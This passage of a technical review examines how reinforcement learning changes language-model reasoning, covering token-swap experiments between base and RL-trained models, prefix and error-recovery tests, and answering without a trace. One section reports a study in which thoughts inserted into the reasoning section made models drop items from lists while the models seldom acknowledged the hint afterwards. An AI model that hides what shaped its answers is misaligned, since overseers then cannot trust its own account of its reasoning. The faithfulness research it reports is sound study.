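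The experimenter can also cap the number of swaps. Once the cap is reached, the primary model finishes the text alone. A cap of 20 allows swaps at the first 20 high-divergence positions, which may not be the 20 most important.

### Repairing the base model and damaging the trained one

The main tests use Qwen2.5-32B and two RL-trained versions of it: SimpleRL, trained with GRPO, and DAPO, trained with a variant of GRPO that allows larger changes. Each condition had 32 responses of up to 8,000 tokens for each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

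| Trained version | Tokens inserted | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL text | 29 (5%) | 25.52% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into RL text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

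The base model roughly matched the RL-trained model's accuracy with a few dozen changed tokens for SimpleRL and a few hundred for DAPO. These counts exclude swaps where both models would have written the same token. With those included, the RL-trained model supplied the token at 75 positions per response for SimpleRL and 410 for DAPO.

The counts are also approximate because they mark where accuracy came close to its target as the cap rose. Accuracy is noisy, particularly with 30 problems, so it can reach the target early by chance. On AIME 2025, changing 13 tokens raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, above SimpleRL's own 12.71%. The researchers suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the RL-trained model's mistakes, but such a small lead could be noise.

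Accuracy rose steadily as the cap increased, so the gain doesn't come from the same one or two swaps in every response. A single swap might still determine whether the model solves a particular problem.

Some recovery is inevitable with this method. At a threshold of zero, the RL-trained model chooses every token on which the two sets of probabilities differ, so the mixture is simply the RL-trained model. *Sparse but Critical* proves a more general result for a rule that uses KL divergence instead of Jensen–Shannon:

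KL(mixture, RL) ≤ threshold × expected number of unswapped tokens.

Here the left side compares the probabilities of whole responses. With a threshold of 0.03 and 1,000 unswapped tokens, the bound is 30, which is too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. The researchers expect the true value to be much lower, because the models nearly agree on most tokens. Enough swaps should therefore recover the gain, so the informative result is how few are needed.

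As a control, the researchers used DAPO's tokens at random positions, and accuracy rose only slowly. The two models agree at most positions, so a random swap usually changes nothing. The control therefore shows that swaps have to fall where the models differ, but not whether DAPO's choices there are better than some other change.

In the reverse test, replacing 29 tokens might ruin a long solution even if those tokens reflected little of what the model learned in training, because a single bad step can make the solution fail. The inserted base tokens were mostly plausible, which makes crude disruption less likely, but the random control covers only the forward direction. A better control would insert the RL-trained model's own second choice at the same positions. If that did as much damage, the test would mainly be measuring how fragile the solutions are.

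### Sparse changes, and denser ones after imitation

To measure how many positions training had changed, the researchers gave both models text written by the RL-trained model. Divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. It was highest on average near the start of the response and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. DAPO changed more positions than SimpleRL and also improved accuracy more.

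How much the two models diverge at a word depends on where in the solution it appears, so a list of words is not enough to identify these positions. For example, "the" is among the most common tokens where divergence is high, yet the models nearly agree at most of its occurrences.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on 42,000 examples of distilled reasoning changed far more positions, and the divergences were larger. Divergence again peaked at the start of the response but stayed high throughout. The fine-tuned model also more often favoured tokens outside the base model's top three.

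This contrast fits how the two methods work. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model itself has sampled, and much of their wording therefore needs no change. Imitation pushes the model towards another writer's wording everywhere, even where it doesn't affect the answer. Some of the extra divergence may therefore be stylistic. The researchers did not run the swap test on the fine-tuned model, so the number of tokens it would need is unknown.

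### Replacing only the disagreements

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler rule, with no threshold, on their Qwen3-4B pair. At each step, their decoder compares the two models' most probable tokens. If these differ, it writes the RL-trained model's top token. If they match, it samples from the base model at the usual temperature of 0.6.

The models disagreed at about 4.0% of tokens, or roughly 250 per response. Swapping tokens at these positions recovered 90.5% of the gain, giving the 18.44% accuracy discussed earlier. On MATH-500, the same rule recovered 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

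This rule does not pick the same positions as a divergence threshold. Suppose training changes the probabilities of two tokens from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%. The top token changes, so Zhang and colleagues' decoder would swap the token, but the divergence is only 0.0002. If they instead go from 95% and 5% to 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.12 but the top token stays the same. In *Sparse but Critical*, the two models had the same top token at around 30% of the positions with a divergence above 0.1.

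The disagreement rule both uses the RL-trained model's token and stops sampling at random from the base model. To separate these two changes, Zhang and colleagues ran a version that began with the same opening word but used the base model's top token at each disagreement.

| Condition | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, "Alright" forced | 13.23% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% |
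| RL-trained model's token at every disagreement | 18.44% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% |

Every response in the fourth row also begins with "Alright", because that is always the first swap. The later swaps add 5.2 points beyond this opening (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the total gain. Using the base model's top token adds 1.5 points, which could be noise given how much the base model's score varies between runs. The other 3.7 points come from using the RL-trained model's tokens instead.

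Even this control is not exact. Once the two versions differ by one token, the later disagreements between the base and RL-trained models will also differ. The control also needs the RL-trained model to find the positions, so the base model could not reach the control's 14.74% score unaided.

The experiment lacks a condition in which the base model chooses its own opening and the RL-trained model supplies only the later tokens. This would test whether the later swaps work just as well without "Alright". As with the writer and reader effects, the share of the gain assigned to each part can depend on which one the experimenter adds first.

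### What the swapped tokens are

Most of the swaps look unremarkable. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses produced with swaps, on 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. They counted 9,099 swaps, excluding those that changed only how the text was split into tokens.

| Kind of change | Share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary content words, such as paraphrases | 74.7% |
| Mathematical formatting | 11.8% |
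| First-person pronouns | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Opening and pause words, such as "Alright" and "Wait" | 2.1% |
| Section headers | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 1.9% |
| The prefix "Re" | 0.5% |

Ten of the 38 responses come from a single problem, so the sample is narrower than its 9,099 changes suggest. The full set of 1,920 responses contains 83,710 different pairs of replaced and replacing tokens, and the 100 most common pairs make up only 16.9% of the swaps. Common swaps include "the" to "we", "Perhaps" to "Maybe" and "So" to "Wait".

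These shares measure how often each kind of change occurs, which may have little to do with how much it helps. A few numbers or pauses could account for most of the improvement, while thousands of paraphrases have no effect. Allowing only one category of swap at a time would test this. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the reflective swaps, at the positions chosen by the RL-trained model, and comparing them with a rule that inserts reflective words equally often.

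One of their examples shows why a pause word looks important. The problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives two families of solutions. In a response with swapped tokens, the count is 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's top token at that point is the start of a new section header, but the RL-trained model's is "Wait". The response continues with a check for overlap, which shows that (0, 0) was counted twice, and gives the correct answer, 117.

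The base model wrote most of this check itself. On its own it never reached 117 in 16 attempts, while the version with swaps did so in 10 of 16 and the RL-trained model in 15 of 16. But the RL-trained model chose 84 of the response's 2,085 tokens, so tokens other than "Wait" may also have helped. Restarting the base model many times just after "118", with and without "Wait", would isolate the word's effect.

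In a second example, a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, a pause doesn't help. The response assumes that the diagonals lie along the coordinate axes. The RL-trained model then supplies "Wait", and the response correctly questions the assumption but still uses it and gets the wrong answer. None of the 16 responses with swaps solved this problem, and neither model solved it alone.

### Inserting reflective words by rule

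Whether a pause helps seems to depend on where it appears. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed rules for inserting pauses into the base model's text without the RL-trained model, using positions suggested by earlier comparisons of the two models. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model began a section header straight after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. A similar rule for the prefix "Re", as in "Re-examining", gave 4.32%, and using both rules gave 2.29%.

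Making "Re" more likely without forcing it gave an accuracy of about 8.5% at both strengths tested. This is within the range of ordinary base-model runs, so the change may have had no effect. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening gave a much lower accuracy of 0.26%.

Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and accuracy was 6.25%. Of the 1,920 responses, 1,472 had no insertions, and 117 of those were correct. Only 3 of the 448 responses with insertions were correct. Hard problems may trigger the rule more often, so this difference alone does not prove that the insertions did harm.

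Everything before the first insertion is ordinary base-model text, so without the rule these responses should have scored about as well overall as the base model normally does. For the total to reach 10.00%, 75 of the 448 would have had to be correct. Even 8.2%, the base model's lowest score across runs, would have required about 40. So the insertions probably spoiled many solutions that were going well.

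The RL-trained model writes "Wait" more often than this rule inserted it, so frequency alone doesn't explain the harm. These failures apply only to the rules tested, and a learned rule that depended on the preceding text might do better.

Finding suitable positions seems easier than choosing the replacement tokens. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where the two models' probabilities differed most, then tried to identify them from the base model's uncertainty alone. A marked position had higher uncertainty than an unmarked one in about 95% of random pairs. The base model's probabilities therefore largely predict where the RL-trained model would differ, but not which token it would choose.

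### Other ways to choose the positions

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) also swap tokens wherever the two models' top tokens differ, but they always write the most probable token instead of sampling. They tested four pairs of models on MATH-500. Swapping 1.0% to 4.1% of tokens reproduced the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly for every pair, and they conclude that these few choices cause its whole advantage over the base model.

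The exact match follows almost entirely from the design. The base model writes its own top token only where it matches the RL-trained model's, and the rule inserts the RL-trained model's token everywhere else, so swapping every disagreement reproduces the RL-trained model's response word for word. The accuracies would match exactly even if the models disagreed on half of all tokens. An exact match is not guaranteed in the test by Zhang and colleagues, because their base model samples wherever the top tokens agree.

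Akgül and colleagues also tried random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens, and these did no better than the base model alone. This is a weak control, since a random choice from 20 candidates will often be a poor one.

Their second rule is more informative because it doesn't guarantee an exact match with the RL-trained model. It inserts the RL-trained model's top token wherever the base model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, is above 1.2. Elsewhere, the base model keeps its own token, even if the RL-trained model's top token is different. Under this rule, 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens came from the RL-trained model. Accuracy matched the RL-trained model's for one Qwen2.5-7B pair, came close for another, and improved on the base model's for the remaining two. For at least the first pair, the differing tokens that the base model kept made no net difference to accuracy.

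Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, use a much larger model as the helper. The base model is Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and tokens come from Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. They score each position by cross-entropy:

CE = −Σ p(v) log q(v) = entropy of p + KL(p, q),

where p is the base model's probabilities and q is the helper's. The helper writes the next token when this score exceeds both a fixed threshold and a multiple of its recent average. Because the score includes the base model's entropy, it can be high even where the two models give identical probabilities. The overlap that the researchers find between disagreement and uncertainty is therefore partly built into the measure.

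With about 4% of tokens from the helper, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 29.1%. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) rose from 36.0% to 61.4%. The researchers report a recovery rate of 91%, but this is for pass@8 and is measured against the reasoning version of the 0.6B model. Against the same model, the recovery rate for accuracy is about 53%. Against the 8B helper, which supplied the tokens, the recovery rate is about 50% for pass@8 and 25% for accuracy.

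With about 13% of tokens swapped, the reported recovery rate is 157%. The small model then does better than its own reasoning version, which shows that some of the gain comes from the helper's greater ability. This result is useful for studying how two models can work together, but it provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning added to the small one.

The controls in this study show that position matters. Supplying about 4% of tokens at selected positions gave an accuracy of 29.1%, while supplying 25% at random positions gave 26.4% and supplying a similar amount at the start gave 25.7%.

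Shen and colleagues classify a third of the helper's tokens as planning words, compared with 1.9% of the base model's text. The large share of ordinary content words in the Qwen3-4B pair doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Shen and colleagues select only sharp spikes in the score, while Zhang and colleagues count every disagreement, including near ties. The two studies also sort words into different categories, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

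In another test, the helper was a distilled Llama model the same size as the base model. Swapping about 20% of tokens recovered about 91% of the pass@8 gap. This fits the finding that imitation makes denser changes than reinforcement learning, although the models and rules differ too much for a firm comparison.

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, argue that such comparisons focus on the size of a change and largely overlook its direction. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays the same when the two models are exchanged, so a high value shows that the probabilities changed but not which tokens became more likely. Huang and colleagues propose extending the change in the same direction beyond where training stopped. Zhang and colleagues cite this work among the studies in which swapped tokens recover most of the RL-trained model's accuracy.

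### Why 4% of the tokens is not 4% of the help

The 96% mainly shows that the two models usually have the same top token. It does not measure how much the base model contributes, because the RL-trained model also processes the whole text and computes its probabilities at every step. Those probabilities determine whether each token is replaced or kept.

The choice of which tokens to swap can carry a lot of information. Specifying 4% of the positions in a 6,217-token response takes about 1,500 bits, before counting which tokens to insert, while an AIME answer takes only 10 bits. Much of the choice is predictable from the base model's uncertainty, so it adds far less new information than 1,500 bits. Still, the small number of swaps doesn't limit how much of the solution they could supply, though nothing suggests that they encode the answer.

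Numbers are a more likely route. They make up only 2.2% of the changes in the 38 successful responses, but that is about five per response. In one geometry problem, a swap changed "DA = 0" to "DA = 6", supplying a value the base model had gotten wrong. To measure how much this matters, an experimenter could forbid swaps that change a number or an arithmetic sign and see how much of the gain remains.

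Each swap also changes everything the base model writes afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, responses with swaps averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the RL-trained model's average. Nearly all the additional tokens count as the base model's, although it would not have written them without the swaps. Over 256 attempts per problem, the base model with swaps solved more problems than the RL-trained model, so it was not simply copying that model.

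Cross-sampling therefore can't separate the writer effect from the reader effect. When the RL-trained model inserts "Wait" after a faulty total, it both adds text and responds to text the base model wrote. The wording it learned and any improvement in how it handles a partial solution can both affect that choice. A high recovery rate shows that the base model can write most of a good solution while the trained model keeps correcting it, but not that the base model could make the same corrections or that the trained model is no better at using a given text.

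## Testing whether the trained model handles the same text better

To measure the reader effect, the experimenter gives both models the same text and compares their accuracy. The text can be an unfinished trace by the base model or a trace with an error or distraction added. The experimenter can also provide no trace and require both models to answer immediately.

### Continuing the base model's text

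The prefix test can measure the reader effect if both models continue the base model's traces, right and wrong, from the same cuts. For a prefix c, the reader effect is

pot(c) for the RL-trained model − pot(c) for the base model,

where pot(c) is the chance of reaching the correct answer from c. With an empty prefix, this difference is simply the whole gain from training. With 20 tokens it may be almost as large, because the trained model still writes nearly all of the trace itself. A large reader effect on a short prefix is therefore poor evidence that the trained model makes better use of the base model's text. It may have ignored that text and started again.

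Measuring the reader effect at several prefix lengths is more informative. If the effect shrinks as the base model's text gets longer, much of the trained model's advantage came from writing the earlier parts of the trace better. Any effect that remains near the end of the trace comes from how the trained model finishes or corrects existing work. The base reader should also be run at a lower temperature, since that alone removed the apparent reader effect in the self-training experiment.

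Another way to limit new writing is to let each model take only one step and score it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, did this with agents, which are models that act over several turns and see the result of each action. They compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO. The earlier version could already reason at length, so it is not a base model in the sense used here.

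The researchers took equal numbers of intermediate states from the two models' runs and had each model propose 16 actions from every state. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, they could calculate exactly how good each move was, assuming the best possible play afterward. In DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn programming task, they scored the code at each step by the share of tests it passed.

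The trained model's actions were better on average than the earlier model's in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states. Some of the remaining states may have been ties, but the trained model's overall average was no higher either. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the model got better at completing tasks but not at choosing the next step from a given history. The reward for complete runs rose by 0.331, while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097.

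This comparison comes close to isolating the reader effect, because both models read the same history and write little afterwards. The trained model's own writing can still affect the result, since a turn can include new reasoning before the action. The average also gives every state equal weight, although a few difficult states may determine whether a run succeeds.

### When the reader seems to matter most

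von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, swapped readers among three reasoning models. They cut each trace at 30% of its length, edited it, and let a model continue it eight times. The table shows how often at least five of the eight continuations were correct, in percent.

| Reader that continues | Trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Trace by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trace by QwQ-32B |
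|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Changing the reader from the smallest model to the largest adds about 32 points, while changing the writer makes a difference of at most 3.2 points. But the study used only correct traces on problems that every model had solved, so most of the prefixes were probably on a workable path before the edit, whichever model had written them. This selection removes much of the writer effect. The readers also differ in size and family, so the 32-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

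The same study found a way in which base-written text might handicap a trained model. Paraphrasing the trace up to the cut, without changing its meaning, removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". They appeared in 15.3% of sentences in unedited traces, but in only 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote after a paraphrased prefix. Seven of the nine models then wrote shorter traces, and paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including false statements.

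The models seem to have adopted the confident style of the text they received. A base model's trace also contains few expressions of doubt, so an RL-trained reader might check its work less after reading it. This would lower the score for base-written text, and the experimenter might blame the text's content. Rewriting the base model's prefix in the trained model's style, without correcting its mathematics, would test for this.

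### What an edited trace can measure

Editing a trace is an older way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning. A well-known early example is *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* cites it for the finding that models sometimes ignore their reasoning entirely when giving a final answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs* itself found that inserted text can have a very large effect. It used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that the models almost always included. The researchers then inserted a thought at the start of the reasoning section telling the model to leave that item out. One version gave a plausible reason, and the other gave an extreme one, that the model hated humans. They generated 15,000 lists without a hint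 and 30,000 with one. The table shows how often the expected item still appeared:

| Model | No hint | Plausible hint | Extreme hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

Each row shows the same model reading different texts, so differences between columns are effects of the text. Differences between rows can't be attributed to training, because the three models differ in too many ways. The model treated a hint in the user's message as the user's request, but treated a hint in the reasoning section as its own decision. An experimenter testing how a model handles its own reasoning should therefore put the edit in the reasoning section. Asking the model afterwards whether the edit affected it is unreliable, because the three models acknowledged the extreme hint in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases.

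Following a hint is also not clearly good or bad handling. A reader that relies more on supplied text will gain from correct text and lose from wrong text. Suppose a reader adopts the conclusion of a correct trace with probability h and that of a wrong trace with probability f, and otherwise solves the problem itself with probability s. Then

accuracy on correct text = h + (1 − h) × s,
accuracy on wrong text = (1 − f) × s.

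The following readers are invented:

| Reader | h | f | s | Correct text | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 30% | 72% | 12% |
| Relies more on any text | 80% | 80% | 30% | 86% | 6% |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 80% | 40% | 30% | 86% | 18% |
| Better at solving problems alone | 60% | 60% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The second and third readers would score the same on a test with only correct traces. The fourth reader improves with both correct and wrong traces, although it uses them the same way as before. An experimenter therefore needs to test each model with correct traces, with wrong traces, and with no trace.

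The part of the trace that the experimenter edits also matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated when a model had settled on its answer by reading the answer's probability from the network's internal layers at each step, then compared this with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two agreed at only 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the reasoning in the trace continued while the internal estimate hardly changed.

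Replacing the text at these steps with text from elsewhere changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be zero. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, though this may be partly because these steps tend to come later. If an experimenter inserts an error after a model has settled on its answer, the model may appear to recover from an error that never affected it. Two models may also settle at different points in the same trace, so the same edit can be a harder test for one than for the other.

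The study includes matched pairs of Qwen2.5 models, one with instruction training and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Agreement between the internal estimate and the trace changed by −0.5 points at 7 billion parameters, +5.6 at 14 billion and −10.6 at 32 billion. Excluding one benchmark reduced the drop at 32 billion to 1.2 points. The mix of mismatches changed more. At 32 billion, steps with little internal change fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, while strong disagreements between the estimate and the trace rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

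These pairs are of limited use for measuring a reader effect because each model wrote its own trace, so a difference between them can come from the text as well as from how the model processes it. The trained models also learned by imitating a stronger model, not through their own reinforcement learning. Giving both models in a pair the same trace and repeating the internal measurements would remove the first problem.

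### Recovering from errors

In their agent experiment, Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested how well the two models recover from a mistake when given the same text. They inserted a wrong action into a run and let each model act from the resulting state. The trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT states, although it had no advantage in ordinary states.

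They also let both models finish the task from these error states. The trained model succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake cases, compared with 38.6% for the earlier model. On DeepCoder-MT, the rates were 38.5% and 22.9%. These are reader effects of 12.7 and 15.6 points, but the completion rates alone don't show that the trained model's advantage is specific to error states, since it also does better when it starts from the beginning. The change in single-step quality is better evidence, and it suggests that reinforcement learning improved how the model handles a bad history but not how it handles an average one.

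It isn't clear how far this applies to mathematics. After each action, an agent gets outside information that can reveal a mistake, such as a failed test or its new position on the grid. A model reading a flawed proof has only the proof and the original problem. Recovery from errors in agent tasks may therefore depend on feedback that a mathematical trace does not provide.

A small experiment in Korean found no such improvement. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2026 study of Korean self-correction, gave models trained with GRPO incorrect model-written solutions to 100 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. Training did not make them correct the mistakes. The paper attributes this to the models' weak reasoning in Korean before training, so the result may not apply to languages in which the starting model reasons well.

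### Recovering from distractions

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models could return to a problem after an interruption. They took a trace on a problem the model could solve, cut it off between 0% and 80% of its length, and added the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different problem. The model then had to continue and answer the original problem. In a second test, they chose problems that the model solved at most once in eight attempts and gave it the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace.

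Three of their 15 models help isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The first is DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the others are versions of it that different groups trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows mathematics results in percent. The recovery results include only problems that each of the 15 models solved in all eight attempts, which largely removes the advantage of being better at solving problems alone.

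| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Recovers from a distraction | Succeeds with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, distilled | 47.5 | 60.6 | 3.0 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, after RL | 55.3 | 82.4 | 4.1 |
| DeepMath-1.5B, after RL | 54.8 | 88.0 | 3.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 7 to 8 points to ordinary accuracy and 22 to 27 points to recovery from unhelpful text, but it hardly changed how often the models could use a stronger model's unfinished reasoning. The guidance test uses very hard problems, though, so it could have missed a small improvement in the use of ordinary traces.

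When the researchers chose difficult problems separately for each model, an average of 18.6% of the guidance prefixes contained the correct answer. Models sometimes rejected that answer and went on to a wrong one. A reader that can keep reasoning can correct a bad trace, but it can also abandon a good one. In the forced-answer test, by contrast, readers reached nearly the same accuracy as the writer, probably by copying.

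For a more controlled comparison, Li and Goyal trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on correct solutions from a larger model, AM-Thinking-32B, and continued with GRPO once imitation had stopped helping. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, compared with 5.4% to 7.6% for ordinary accuracy and 8.3% to 8.7% for the use of guidance. Further imitation training did not produce the same improvement. Li and Goyal had chosen these models partly because the models recovered poorly, which left more room for improvement than usual.

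They suggest that imitation shows a model only successful solutions, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own failed attempts and rewards it for getting back on track. They leave this explanation for later work. If it is correct, the model should improve less when every successful response containing a corrected mistake is removed from training.

These scores may still reflect differences in the text as well as in how well each model handles it, because each model received its own trace and its own distraction, and training could have changed both. An RL-trained model might write clearer traces that are easier to return to, or openings that are less distracting. Li and Goyal could separate these explanations by giving the same set of interrupted traces to the models from before and after training.

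Many failures on the test may also have come from models losing track of which problem to solve, rather than from an inability to correct reasoning. Distractions did the most harm at the start of the trace, before the model had restated the original problem. When the researchers kept the first paragraph of the original trace, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. Recovery also had little relation to ordinary accuracy across all the models. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest accuracy, at 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. A large gain in recovery therefore may not explain much of the gain on undisturbed problems.

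Adding the word "Wait" can help with this kind of distraction. When von Recum and colleagues added it after their edits on logic problems, recovery rose by 20.5 points if the edit began an unrelated line of reasoning 10% of the way through the trace, but by only 0.9 points if it was a wrong reasoning step at the same position. "Wait" may prompt a trained model to return to the question without helping it find a specific mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the same word into the base model's text by rule usually lowered accuracy, so its effect could depend on which model reads the text. Testing this would require inserting "Wait" at the same positions in the same traces for both the base and trained models in a pair.

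### A recovery test for a base model and its RL-trained version

For the Qwen3-4B pair, the experimenter could save traces from both writers and make two copies of each, one with an arithmetic error and one without. Both models would continue every copy. The quantity of interest is the difference between how much the error costs each reader:

[A(RL, with error) − A(RL, no error)] − [A(base, with error) − A(base, no error)],

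where A is the reader's accuracy on the same set of traces. A positive value means that the error cost the RL-trained reader fewer points.

The copy without an error is essential because a model will often fail on a second attempt at a problem it solved once, even without an edit. If the experimenter chooses problems that a model solved once, and the model solves them 60% of the time, the error would appear to lower its accuracy by 40 points even if it had no effect.

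Low accuracy also limits how many points an error can take away. A base reader that scores 10% without the error can lose at most 10 points, while an RL-trained reader that scores 20% can lose 20. If the error halved both scores, the trained reader would lose more points and could look more fragile. Using problems that both models solve reliably avoids this, but leaves out the difficult problems that account for most of the gain from training. Reporting results separately for easy and hard problems would make this trade-off visible.

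### Answering without a trace

With no trace, neither model can benefit from better intermediate text. If the RL-trained model still gives more correct answers, the improvement comes from how the network processes the question. Experimenters can approach this condition gradually by limiting how much each model does before answering. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues reduced the number of turns in the agent experiment, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. They also calculated how many tasks could be solved within each limit, and the advantage was small even at limits where many tasks were still solvable.

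Reinforcement learning can nevertheless improve immediate answers when it rewards them directly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions without writing reasoning. Another language model judged the answers, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not improve by memorizing those answers.

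| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before RL | 63.54% | 30.15% | 23.52% | 5.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after RL | 69.89% | 46.39% | 31.44% | 4.74% |
| OLMo-2-7B, before RL | 54.86% | 22.79% | 21.07% | 3.56% |
| OLMo-2-7B, after RL | 65.85% | 36.91% | 27.48% | 4.33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before RL | 49.39% | 21.42% | 16.96% | 4.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after RL | 59.94% | 34.12% | 22.27% | 3.88% |

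Accuracy rose on the first three benchmarks for every model. On SimpleQA, a set of very difficult factual questions, it fell for two models and rose for the third, each time by less than a point. Such small, mixed changes look more like no effect than a real loss of knowledge.

Yang and colleagues argue that training made the model more likely to give correct answers that it already produced occasionally, rather than adding facts. To test this, they sampled 128 answers to each question from the untrained model and looked at the questions on which its most probable answer was wrong. On Natural Questions, if 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were correct, the trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time. If none were correct, it was correct only 6% to 13% of the time.

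Repeated sampling gave similar results. With one or two attempts, the trained model often matched the untrained model's accuracy with 16 or 32. The gap between them was much smaller at 256 attempts. This account also explains the SimpleQA results, because when a model almost never answers correctly, there are few correct answers for the reward to reinforce.

Training never rewarded the model for recalling the facts in the test questions, so it must have improved recall more generally. The results don't establish how. Even the 6% to 13% of answers that had not appeared in 128 samples may have had a very low but nonzero probability, since an answer with a probability of 0.5% has about a 53% chance of not appearing in 128 independent samples.

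Some of the gain might also come from short reasoning that the models learned to include in their answers. When the researchers required an exact match with the reference answer, the gain for Llama on Natural Questions fell from 16.2 points to 2.0. They attribute this to correct answers that received no reward because they were worded differently. But an exact-match rule also rejects answers with extra text, while a language model judge might accept an answer that follows short reasoning. Comparing answer lengths before and after training would help separate these explanations. Reasoning in the answers is unlikely to account for the whole gain, because asking the untrained models to reason step by step helped much less than reinforcement learning did.

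This experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change the answers a model gives without a reasoning trace. It doesn't show that training on long mathematical reasoning changes them as a side effect, because the reward in this experiment measured exactly those immediate answers.

### Reasoning that reappears in the answer

A model can still reason when its reasoning mode is switched off. With thinking off, the prompt to a Qwen3 model already contains an empty reasoning section, so the model goes straight to its visible answer, which can still contain a long solution.

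In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to three Qwen3 models in this mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words or phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per answer. The smaller models changed in the same direction. The researchers call this thinking leakage, because reasoning from the model's thinking mode reappears in the visible answer.

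Even before training, this test included a written trace. An answer of 2,700 tokens is nearly as long as the traces that Qwen3-4B-Base wrote on AIME. A reader who saw only the label "no thinking" might conclude that the trained network had become much better at solving problems immediately, but the test compared a shorter written solution with a longer one.

To see where the training was leading, the researchers exaggerated it. If W is the original weights and ΔW the change from training, they used

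W + c × ΔW

with values of c above 1 and no further training. At c = 3, accuracy reached 72%, close to the 74% that the original model scored in thinking mode. The answers averaged about 19,200 tokens and 120 expressions of reflection, also close to thinking mode. About half of them contained the marker that normally closes the reasoning section, although nothing in the prompt called for it. It usually appeared about 91% of the way through the answer, compared with 92% in thinking mode.

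At c = 5, accuracy fell to 42% and most answers hit the token limit. The 72% is the best result from several settings, and the researchers chose among them using the same 90 problems. With two answers per problem, its standard error is also more than three points, so the experiment can't show that thinking mode is a strict upper limit. The closing marker reappeared at its usual position, which is stronger evidence that training had moved the model towards its existing way of reasoning.

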